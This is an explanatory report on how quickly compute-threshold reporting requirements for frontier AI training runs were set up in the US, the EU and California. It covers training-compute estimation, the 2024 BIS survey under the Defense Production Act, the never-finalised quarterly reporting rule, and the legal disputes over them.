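# How quickly compute-threshold reporting requirements for frontier AI training runs were put in place

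## What a compute-threshold reporting requirement is, and when it counts as in place

A compute-threshold reporting requirement is a legal duty to disclose information about an AI model whose training uses more than a fixed amount of computation. Depending on the law, the developer must report to a government office or to the public, either before training starts, during training or only when the model reaches customers. Since 2023 the US federal government, the European Union and California have each imposed or proposed such a duty. All of them target the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, usually called frontier models.

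How long each reporting requirement took to put in place depends on which date counts as the end. A law can bind companies before any office is able to receive their reports, and an office can collect reports for a year before it can fine companies that don't report. These dates therefore need to be defined, as does the quantity that triggers the requirement.

### Training compute and how developers estimate it

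Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes data. Most of the arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually handle fractions, so the common unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

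FLOP measures the total number of operations performed, and FLOP per second measures how fast a machine performs them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, one chip would need more than half a million weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP. The two units are easy to confuse in the American texts because the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used both, with a total of 10^26 operations for a model and a speed of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster.

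Developers estimate the total from a few known quantities. For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of data, the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model processes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of the same name for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain where the six comes from. In the forward pass the model turns its input into a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter for each token: a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass the computer works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, and this costs about twice as much. Two plus four makes six.

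Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked case because Meta published the inputs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) the company's Llama team gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. So

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the total that Meta itself reported. That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that the federal government and California chose. On size alone, the same training run lies above the line in Brussels and below it in Washington and Sacramento.

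The estimate omits some operations, notably those that grow with the length of text the model handles at once. When Erben and colleagues added those operations for Llama, they got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more. A gap of that size doesn't matter here, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%. That margin matters mainly to developers close to the threshold, since a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be a true 1.04 × 10^25.

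A bigger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below every threshold discussed here. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and lead to the wrong conclusion that the model needed reporting in Europe.

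A developer can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Erben and colleagues, and the Commission's worked example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100. If the chips ran without a break at 40% of that speed, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues consider normal, the cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP on about the eighteenth day. It would reach Llama's total after roughly 68 days and 10^26 FLOP after six months.

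Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months. If a government takes a year to set up its reporting requirement, a developer could complete three to six such runs back to back in that time.

Laws also differ over which computation to include. The Commission's general rule counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, even that used to generate private synthetic data the developer later discards, but excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments. California's statute counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Both rules depart from the earlier advice of Heim and Koessler, who recommended counting only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% more compute, and that developers repeat it so often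 that measuring every version would be a heavy burden.

### Why lawmakers used compute as a trigger

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Its training compute can be estimated earlier because a large training run ties up thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so the developer has to plan it, and the plan contains the numbers used in the compute formulas. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can usually tell that a model will cross the threshold one to four weeks before the main run begins, though they had little public information to work from. The Commission relies on this planning when it asks developers to estimate compute before the main run starts.

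California wrote the preference into its statute, SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

A compute threshold also covers few firms, because compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. Startups and university groups rarely spend $70 million on one model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of the federal reporting scheme, estimated in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds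 for models and clusters. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations was bound to cover smaller companies too, because reaching it costs only about $7 million.

A compute threshold is also harder to evade than a threshold based on most other measures. A developer can tune a model to score just under a benchmark limit with little loss, but cutting training compute while using the same methods generally produces a weaker model. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs.

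A recurring objection is that training compute is a poor measure of a model's danger. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, acknowledge this weakness. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk, but each of these links is loose. Techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Hooker, a critic they reply to, doubted that compute was a sound proxy for risk at all and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler expected the link to loosen gradually. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened,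 partly because newer models gain ability by doing more computation while they answer.

How much this matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts compute as a regulatory trigger but rejects it as a basis for high-stakes decisions, and Heim and Koessler likewise want it only as a first filter, followed by closer tests. That seems right. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model trained below the threshold is more serious, because the developer files no report and the authority may not know it has missed anything. The choice of unit is a separate matter from where the threshold is set and how fast the industry passes it.

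### Four requirements and how they differ

Four requirements, two of them federal, make up the record so far:

- In the United States, BIS sent a compulsory survey in early 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning dual-use foundation models (the 2023 order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health), and they had to give the bureau information on the subjects listed in the order, which set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations.
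- BIS then proposed a federal rule under which any US company or person carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions.
- In the European Union, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, under the European Commission's text of *Article 52* of the AI Act.
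- In California, SB 53 obliges anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report on deploying it and to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), while developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

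The BIS survey was a one-off, carried out under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel information from industry for national defense. A bureau with that kind of power can send questions to a list of companies and set a deadline, but a company owes nothing further once it has replied, even if it starts a much larger model the next month. The 2023 order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which requires a standing duty to report whenever a condition is met or a date falls due. A standing duty takes more drafting. The BIS proposal had to set quarterly dates, a 30-day limit for answering questions, a procedure for correcting incomplete reports and a rule on when a company with nothing new to report could stop writing in. But it would also have covered models that nobody had yet planned when the survey went out.

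The EU also differs from California in requiring notification, which means that a developer must tell a public authority when a particular model has met the threshold or will meet it, and give the estimated compute to two significant figures. California mostly requires disclosure, meaning information that a developer publishes or files about a model or its safety practices. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state that a training run above 10^26 operations is under way. The transparency report is due only at deployment, so a company could train such a model for months and keep it in-house without having to produce one.

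All four are reporting duties rather than licensing schemes. A license would make the developer wait for the regulator's permission before acting, whereas a reporting duty only requires it to send information. The EU's two-week period can run while training is already under way, and a developer that contests its model's classification must still meet the law's other duties in the meantime. BIS planned to send its questions after a company had notified it, and nothing in its draft would have delayed the training run until the company answered. The Commission can demand safety measures or the recall of a model from the market, but these powers let it intervene afterward and don't require developers to get approval before training.

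Companies complain when a licensing office is slow to open, because they have to wait for it. If a reporting office is slow to open, training continues and the government knows less about it, so the pressure to hurry has to come from inside the government or from the public.

### Five dates on which a requirement might be "in place"

A reporting requirement passes up to five milestones:

1. *Adopted.* The body with power to make the requirement binding has approved its final text. A proposal does not count, however detailed.
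2. *Applying.* A developer that meets the conditions is under a legal duty to report, whether or not anyone can yet punish a failure.
3. *Channel open.* The authority has told developers where and how to report, and the form, portal or mailbox works. For documents that a developer publishes on its own website this milestone has no meaning. It matters only for what goes to an authority.
4. *Reports received.* The first report due under the requirement has reached the authority, or the first required document has appeared in public.
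5. *Enforceable.* An authority may lawfully penalize a developer that fails to report, or force it to comply.

The dates on which a requirement could count as in place can be far apart. In an invented example, a parliament votes on March 1 of year one to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The duty starts three months later. The responsible ministry has to hire staff and build a secure portal, which opens in December. The first developer to plan a run of that size files its report the following May. The ministry can impose fines starting two years after the duty begins, because parliament wanted to give companies time to adjust.

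| Milestone | Date in the invented law | Months after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | March 1, year one | 0 |
| Applying | June 1, year one | 3 |
| Channel open | December 1, year one | 9 |
| Reports received | May 1, year two | 14 |
| Enforceable | June 1, year three | 27 |

The minister can truthfully claim that the requirement was in place within three months, but a critic who counts a requirement only once there is a penalty for ignoring it would be equally right to say that it took more than two years. Between June and December of year one, a developer would have had a duty to report but no official place to send the report.

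A reporting requirement can apply before it is enforceable. The EU's notification duty took effect a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring it, though the Commission stated in its guidelines that the duty was no less binding during that year. A one-off survey, by contrast, can reach several milestones on the same day, because the letter that imposes the duty also includes the questions and the address for replies.

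"Reports received" is the hardest of the five to interpret, because its date depends on developers as well as on the authority. If no company trains a model above the threshold, even an authority with a working portal will receive nothing. The low end of the BIS estimate was zero companies, so a lack of reports to the bureau could have meant that the government was slow, that companies were not complying, or that nobody had yet reached the threshold. The date can also be hard for outsiders to establish, because the reports are often confidential. Often the only evidence is a statement by the authority or by a company that filed.

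For the EU and California, the count starts when the law was adopted. For the two federal measures, it has to start with the president's order of October 2023, which committed the government to collecting the information. The proposed rule was never adopted.

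## A one-off compulsory survey: the US demand of 2023 and 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to make the largest AI developers report to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its questions on January 26, 2024, the 88th day. It could move that fast because it already had the legal power and a survey program, and only had to write to companies it could identify. But the survey gave the government only one set of answers, and officials have never said publicly which companies replied or when.

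### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the Biden administration's order required reports from developers and from owners of large computing clusters. Companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, or showing that they intended to, had to describe any training under way or planned and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the model weights and how they secured them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws and dangerous abilities, and what they had done in response. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

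Parts of this scheme rested on work that nobody had done yet. Commerce had to define the technical thresholds after consulting three other departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order set no deadline for that. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, so its guidance was due six months after the reporting duty. Either task could have held up the survey, but the order included a temporary rule for each. Until NIST finished, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state groups obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, these applied:

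| Covered by the duty | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second |

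The threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times lower than the general one. At the rental prices behind Heim and Koessler's estimates, that many operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Only the richest companies could afford a cluster that met the cluster threshold. It would need about 101,000 H100 chips, each performing 989 trillion operations per second, or six times as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster that size would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

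Few if any models had passed 10^26 operations by early 2024, so a demand limited to finished models might have produced no responses. The order also covered companies that intended to build such a model, so BIS could survey them.

### How BIS issued the survey in 88 days

The Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from developers and cluster owners within 90 days. That was too little time for the usual federal process of drafting a rule, inviting comments and revising it, so Commerce needed a power it could use at once. Commerce had the same 90 days for a related measure on foreign customers who train models with US cloud companies, but there it only had to propose a regulation.

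The legal authority for the survey came from the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to let the government steer industry toward military needs, and its best-known provisions let a president put government orders ahead of private ones or subsidize production. Section 705 is a supporting power to gather information. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may obtain information and reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. But someone with the proper authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

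BIS already had this power. President Obama had delegated it to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 in 2012, and the department had passed it on to BIS. The bureau had long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense, asking companies about subjects such as production, supply chains, research and finances. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from a legal research institute, cites a recent example, an assessment of information and communications technology supply chains that BIS finished in February 2022. BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

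The survey program also had a paperwork clearance. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency cannot penalize anyone for ignoring its questions unless they carry a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. For new questions, the agency normally has to allow 60 days of public comment and then at least another 30 while OMB reviews them, which would have used up the whole 90 days. BIS already had a general clearance, number 0694-0119, for national security assessments of US industry. In the September 2024 Federal Register notice proposing the quarterly reporting rule, BIS said that it conducts its surveys of critical industries under that number and intended to use it for the new rule as well. BIS did not say outright that the January survey used this clearance, but that is the most likely explanation, since the survey needed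 a clearance and BIS had this one for such work.

BIS also had to choose the recipients. A general rule has to define its scope clearly enough for any company to tell whether it must report, whereas a survey needs only a list of recipients. Under BIS's existing survey regulations, nobody has to respond until the bureau issues a survey, as lawyers explained in Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*. BIS has not explained how it identified the companies that were building or planning dual-use foundation models, but there were few obvious candidates, and they were well known. A week after the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the kind of companies that would have to report.

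A mailing list of developers may have missed some of those whom section 4.2 covered. BIS's description of the recipients does not include companies that owned very large clusters but trained no models of their own, nor does it mention developers of biological models. BIS said in its September notice that a separate survey would cover biological models above 10^23 operations, which suggests that it had not yet surveyed their developers.

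Anyone who willfully failed to comply with the survey risked prosecution under section 705, which carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a training run above the threshold, so any deterrent came from the threat of prison and the publicity of a trial. The government could also ask a federal court to order a company to answer, which would probably have been more useful because the government wanted the information more than it wanted a conviction.

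### What is known of the answers

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, mentioned the survey at a public event on the day BIS issued it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI recorded the remark in a public tracker of the order's 150 requirements. Raimondo said companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. On January 29 the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the order's 90-day actions. It said that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information" with Commerce and must also report large computing clusters.

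Both statements made the duty sound permanent, but in September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security called the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Under the notice it published that week, companies that had already answered would have to report changes since the survey only if the new rule took effect. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) wrote that the White House's claim in January "now appears" to have referred to this survey. So for more than seven months, specialists outside the companies concerned had been unsure what the government had imposed.

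Stanford HAI had the same difficulty when it checked the White House's claims. Its *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (February 2024) marked an action "implemented" only if there was enough public evidence of full implementation apart from the White House's own fact sheet. It marked an action "in progress" if the agency had done only part of the work, if the extent of the work was unclear, or if the task needed continuing effort. The White House counted 21 actions due within 90 days as complete. Stanford HAI confirmed 11 as implemented and eight as in progress, and could not verify the other two. The February paper reported the 19 actions in these two groups as a 90% success rate, but Stanford HAI's later summary, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, cited only the 11 confirmed as implemented, or 52%.

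Stanford HAI rated the two reporting duties in section 4.2 "in progress". Commerce had not revealed its dealings with the companies, what they had told it, or even which companies had to comply. There was even less evidence about clusters, because Raimondo had not mentioned them. Stanford HAI accepted that national security could justify some of the secrecy. It also noted that full implementation would require Commerce to keep collecting and reviewing developers' information despite resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. By May 31, 2024, its researchers had found no further conclusive evidence.

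BIS carried out the survey two days before its deadline, according to the date in its September notice. Stanford HAI could not have known this when it last updated its ratings in June, but its "in progress" rating was still fair because the order called for continuing reports, which one survey could not supply.

The earliest official evidence of replies also dates from September 2024, when BIS wrote that it had collected information through the survey and referred to companies that had completed it. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) gave slightly more detail, stating that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary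 of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) contains the same sentence, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither statement gives the companies' names, the number that replied or the dates, and no later official statement is known to do so.

The law partly explains this silence. Section 705 forbids officials to publish information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. But the rule protects what companies wrote, so it seems unlikely to have stopped Commerce from saying how many companies received the survey and how many replied.

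The survey's dates, as far as the public record gives them, are these:

| Milestone | Date for the January 2024 survey | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | January 26, 2024 | 88 |
| Applying | January 26, 2024 | 88 |
| Channel open | January 26, 2024, if the survey included instructions for replying | 88 |
| Reports received | By September 9, 2024; BIS gave no exact date | 315 at most |
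| Enforceable | Once the deadline for replies had passed; BIS did not publish it | Unknown |

The 88 days therefore measure how long the government took to issue the survey. The first response could have arrived within weeks of that or as late as the following summer.

### Whether the Defense Production Act covers AI reporting

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists argued that Biden had stretched a defense production law to regulate a largely civilian technology. Mehra (2025) set out the case in detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

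Mehra begins with section 705, which allows a president to gather information necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. The information must therefore serve the act's purposes, which Mehra reads as securing goods and services for national defense. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power extends to "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" in support of national defense. The government can conduct such a study without a shortage and without ordering anyone to produce anything afterward. Mehra quotes the added sentence but bases the argument on the older wording.

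The next premise is that Congress gave "national defense" a limited meaning. The statutory definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and directly related activities. Mehra argues that general worries about the misuse of AI fall outside it. In its September notice, BIS responded by tying each kind of information to defense. It said that manufacturers already used AI in military aircraft, in devices that intercept signals and in cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know how many US companies could build advanced models, whether those models were reliable, how well developers protected them from attack, and what an enemy might do with them. That reasoning fits the definition comfortably, but its timing is a weakness, because BIS published it more than seven months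 after sending the survey.

Mehra also points to earlier uses of the act. Truman and Eisenhower used it to prioritize defense contracts during the Korean War, Carter to fund research into synthetic fuels, and Trump to get ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra argues that each use met a tangible need, whereas AI is not in short supply, and puts the AI market's revenue in the year after Biden's order at more than $214 billion. But these examples involve the powers to direct and fund production, while section 705 has mostly been used for surveys, including the one on AI in 1994. Another popular version of the objection is that the act is about production, not restriction. LawAI considered this legally dubious, and it fits a survey poorly because a survey restricts nothing.

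Mehra also charges that Biden wanted the information for purposes unrelated to defense, such as preventing bias, labeling AI-generated content and protecting jobs. But the passages Mehra quotes come from the order's opening sections on its general purpose and principles. Section 4.2 deals with security against theft and sabotage, and with dangers such as biological weapons and software attacks. It does not cover bias, labeling or jobs. Mehra's suspicion that the government wanted the answers to help it design future regulation is better supported. The White House announced the demand as one of its measures to manage AI's risks and did not mention industrial capacity. A skeptical judge could have concluded that BIS added the defense rationale afterward.

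Mehra relies on two lines of cases to assess how courts would have ruled. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*, judges hesitate to read a power of great economic or political importance into a statute unless Congress clearly granted it. That doctrine seems unlikely to cover one questionnaire for a handful of very rich companies, and Mehra gives no figure for what it cost them. *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* is a more threatening precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court looked for a clear connection between an order by President Clinton and the purposes of the law he had invoked, and it did not accept that a beneficial result was enough.

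Yet Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If the act can support that demand, it can reach AI developers, and the remaining dispute is over which questions the government may ask and what reasons it must give.

The objectors' strongest argument is against the order's demand for information "on an ongoing basis". LawAI rejected most of their arguments but agreed that this demand was unusual, because earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment. It also noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data, saying it would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. By sending a single survey, BIS stayed close to its established practice. This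 was the quickest way to meet the deadline and the easiest to defend in court.

No court is known to have ruled on the dispute. Nobody had sued when LawAI wrote its memorandum in July 2024, and Mehra was still discussing a hypothetical case in January 2025, the month President Trump revoked the order.

The act itself remained available to later presidents. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Congress moved the act's expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, and that in April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would, among other changes, expand the definition of national defense. The legal publication Lawfare has since included the act in a shortlist of laws that might let a president require AI companies to submit their models for vetting, which would go well beyond asking them questions.

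## A standing federal rule: proposed in 2024, never in force

To meet the 2023 order's requirement for continuing reports, BIS released a draft permanent rule on September 9, 2024, 315 days after the order. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the draft on September 11, and BIS accepted comments until October 11. BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The draft never bound any company, and the federal government has since turned to voluntary arrangements.

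### Why a continuing duty needed a rule

Under a rule, each company checks its own plans against published conditions and reports to BIS if it meets them. BIS could have kept its information current by repeating the survey every few months, but it would have had to find every new developer and cluster owner itself, which would have become harder as more companies bought or rented enough chips to meet the conditions.

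A rule takes longer to make than a survey because the agency normally has to consider public comments before it issues a final text. BIS also classed its draft as a "significant regulatory action", so White House officials had to review it.

The Federal Register notice set out a two-step process. A company with something to report would first send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a short email. BIS would then send back questions on the subjects listed in the 2023 order, such as cybersecurity and red-team results. The email would have replaced the mailing list BIS drew up for its survey, and the questions would have repeated the survey. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said in its announcement that the rule built on the bureau's long history of surveying the defense industry.

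### What would have triggered a report

The proposed rule would have required a US company or person to notify BIS of any training run of more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report acquiring, developing or coming to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, if connections faster than 300 gigabits per second linked its machines. Both requirements also covered plans to do these things within six months. The draft did not include the order's lower threshold for biological models.

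The cluster definition differed from the order's in two ways. BIS tripled the minimum connection speed, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data center. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between A and C.

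BIS also specified how to count operations. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the basic step in training a neural network, would have counted as two operations, as it does in the standard formula for training compute. Cluster owners would have had to calculate peak speed without "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's advertised peak speed for its H100 chip is twice as high with sparsity as without it, so a cluster could have crossed the threshold with half as many chips if sparsity counted.

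The reporting trigger for models depended only on compute. The draft contained a long definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the ability to help a non-expert build a biological weapon, but a company would not have had to decide whether its model met that definition before notifying BIS.

BIS defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it set the threshold for a "training run" and did not explain whether successive runs on the same model added up. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run exceeded the threshold, even though the total of 1.2 × 10^26 did. California's law avoids this problem by adding the compute used in later training to that of the original run.

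### The reporting calendar

The draft gave companies these deadlines:

| What the company had to send | When |
|---|---|
| Notice of covered activities, including those planned for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answers to BIS's questions | Within 30 days of receiving them |
| A corrected version of an incomplete notice or answer | Within 14 days of hearing from BIS |
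| Replies to follow-up questions | Within 7 days, unless BIS agreed to an extension |
| Confirmation that it had nothing new to report | Every quarter for seven quarters after its last notice |

The last requirement would have let BIS distinguish a company that had stopped training large models from one that had stopped obeying the rule. A company that gave notice in April 2025 and then had no further activity to report would have had to confirm that every quarter until January 2027. After that, it could have stopped filing until it had something to report again. A company that had never crossed a threshold would not have had to file anything, so BIS would have learned nothing from its silence.

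How useful the quarterly dates would have been depends on how long a training run takes. A cluster exactly at the threshold can perform 10^20 operations per second, so at full speed it would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to reach the threshold for a model. No cluster keeps up its theoretical peak. At 40% of that speed it would need

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 28.9 days.

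Suppose a company with such a cluster plans to start a run on June 1. It notifies BIS on April 15, and BIS sends its questions a week later. The answers are due on May 22, before training starts. If BIS finds them incomplete and asks for corrections on May 29, the company has until June 12, when the run is already 40% done. The draft set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so a slow or understaffed bureau could easily have received the first answers after the run ended.

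BIS might not have learned of a run planned at short notice until after it ended. If the same company had decided on April 16 to start training on April 20, it would have finished around May 19, but its next notice would not have been due until July 15. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions, so BIS might not have received any detail until mid-August. BIS would often have had some earlier warning, because few companies can assemble about 100,000 H100 chips without months of planning, and acquiring the cluster would have required its own notice. A developer that rented the chips might not have given that warning, although the cluster's owner should have reported the cluster.

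The reporting burden would have been small, since BIS expected it to total 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If 15 companies had filed, the top of BIS's estimate, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Even at $200 an hour, the whole industry would have paid $1 million a year, while Heim and Koessler put the cost of a single training run at the threshold at about $70 million. BIS added that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded the compute used to train "all or virtually all" models then in use, so some companies might have reported only clusters and plans in the first year.

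### What commenters asked BIS to change

BIS sought comment in particular on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information it called extremely sensitive. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, criticized the reliance on computing power. This objection was more basic than the question BIS had asked, which was only where to set the thresholds. It is also weaker against a reporting requirement than against a licensing scheme.

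Safety groups wanted BIS to collect more information and collect it sooner. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the draft in its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), but thought that quarterly reports could miss important developments because a model may show a new ability within days. It asked BIS to make companies report, within one week of discovery, any dual-use capability they could not reasonably have expected from their planned work.

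This would have closed a gap, though a company could dispute what it ought to have expected. Chaudhry also wanted the first notice to summarize all relevant past work and existing security measures. That was easier to justify, since an official would learn little from a plan for a new model without knowing how well the company protects its current ones.

The institute asked for raw red-teaming data, anomalous results and anonymized profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. Chaudhry wrote that companies usually report averages, which can hide rare but dangerous results. If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon in one attempt out of 1,000, its average score will look reassuring, but an attacker can keep trying. However, the raw data might include those instructions. The more BIS collected, the more damage a leak could do, which made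 its question about storage harder to answer.

The draft rule only partly addressed how companies' information would be protected. Their responses would have had the confidentiality that section 705 of the Defense Production Act already gives to survey responses, but the method for submitting detailed answers was left to later instructions. Companies would have sent the first notice, which would have revealed their training plans for the next six months, by email.

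Chaudhry also proposed ways to check whether companies told the truth. BIS would keep a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chipmakers would report big sales to it, and data centers would report the number and type of chips they held. Cloud companies would verify the identity of domestic customers who used a lot of computing power and ask what they intended to do with it. Later, mechanisms built into the chips could confirm where they were and how their owners used them. Chaudhry kept the order's connection speed threshold of 100 gigabits per second for the registry, which would have covered more clusters than BIS's threshold of 300. These measures would have let BIS compare a developer's notice with its suppliers' reports, but they would also have brought many more companies into the scheme and required a much larger bureau.

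The institute also asked for a confidential channel through which employees could report risks that their employer had missed or concealed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a similar voluntary channel for staff and outsiders, such as independent evaluators, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. An agency normally responds to comments when it issues its final rule. BIS never issued one, so it is unknown which of these changes it would have accepted.

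### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 order on the first day of his second term, 448 days after Biden signed it and 101 days after comments on the draft rule closed. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which canceled a long list of Biden's directives. Commerce no longer had to require reports, but the revocation left in place the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation that gave the department its survey powers, so BIS could still have demanded information from AI companies if the new administration had wanted it.

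Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It told White House officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The reporting rule was still a proposal, so it had no legal force and no company had been required to send BIS quarterly notices.

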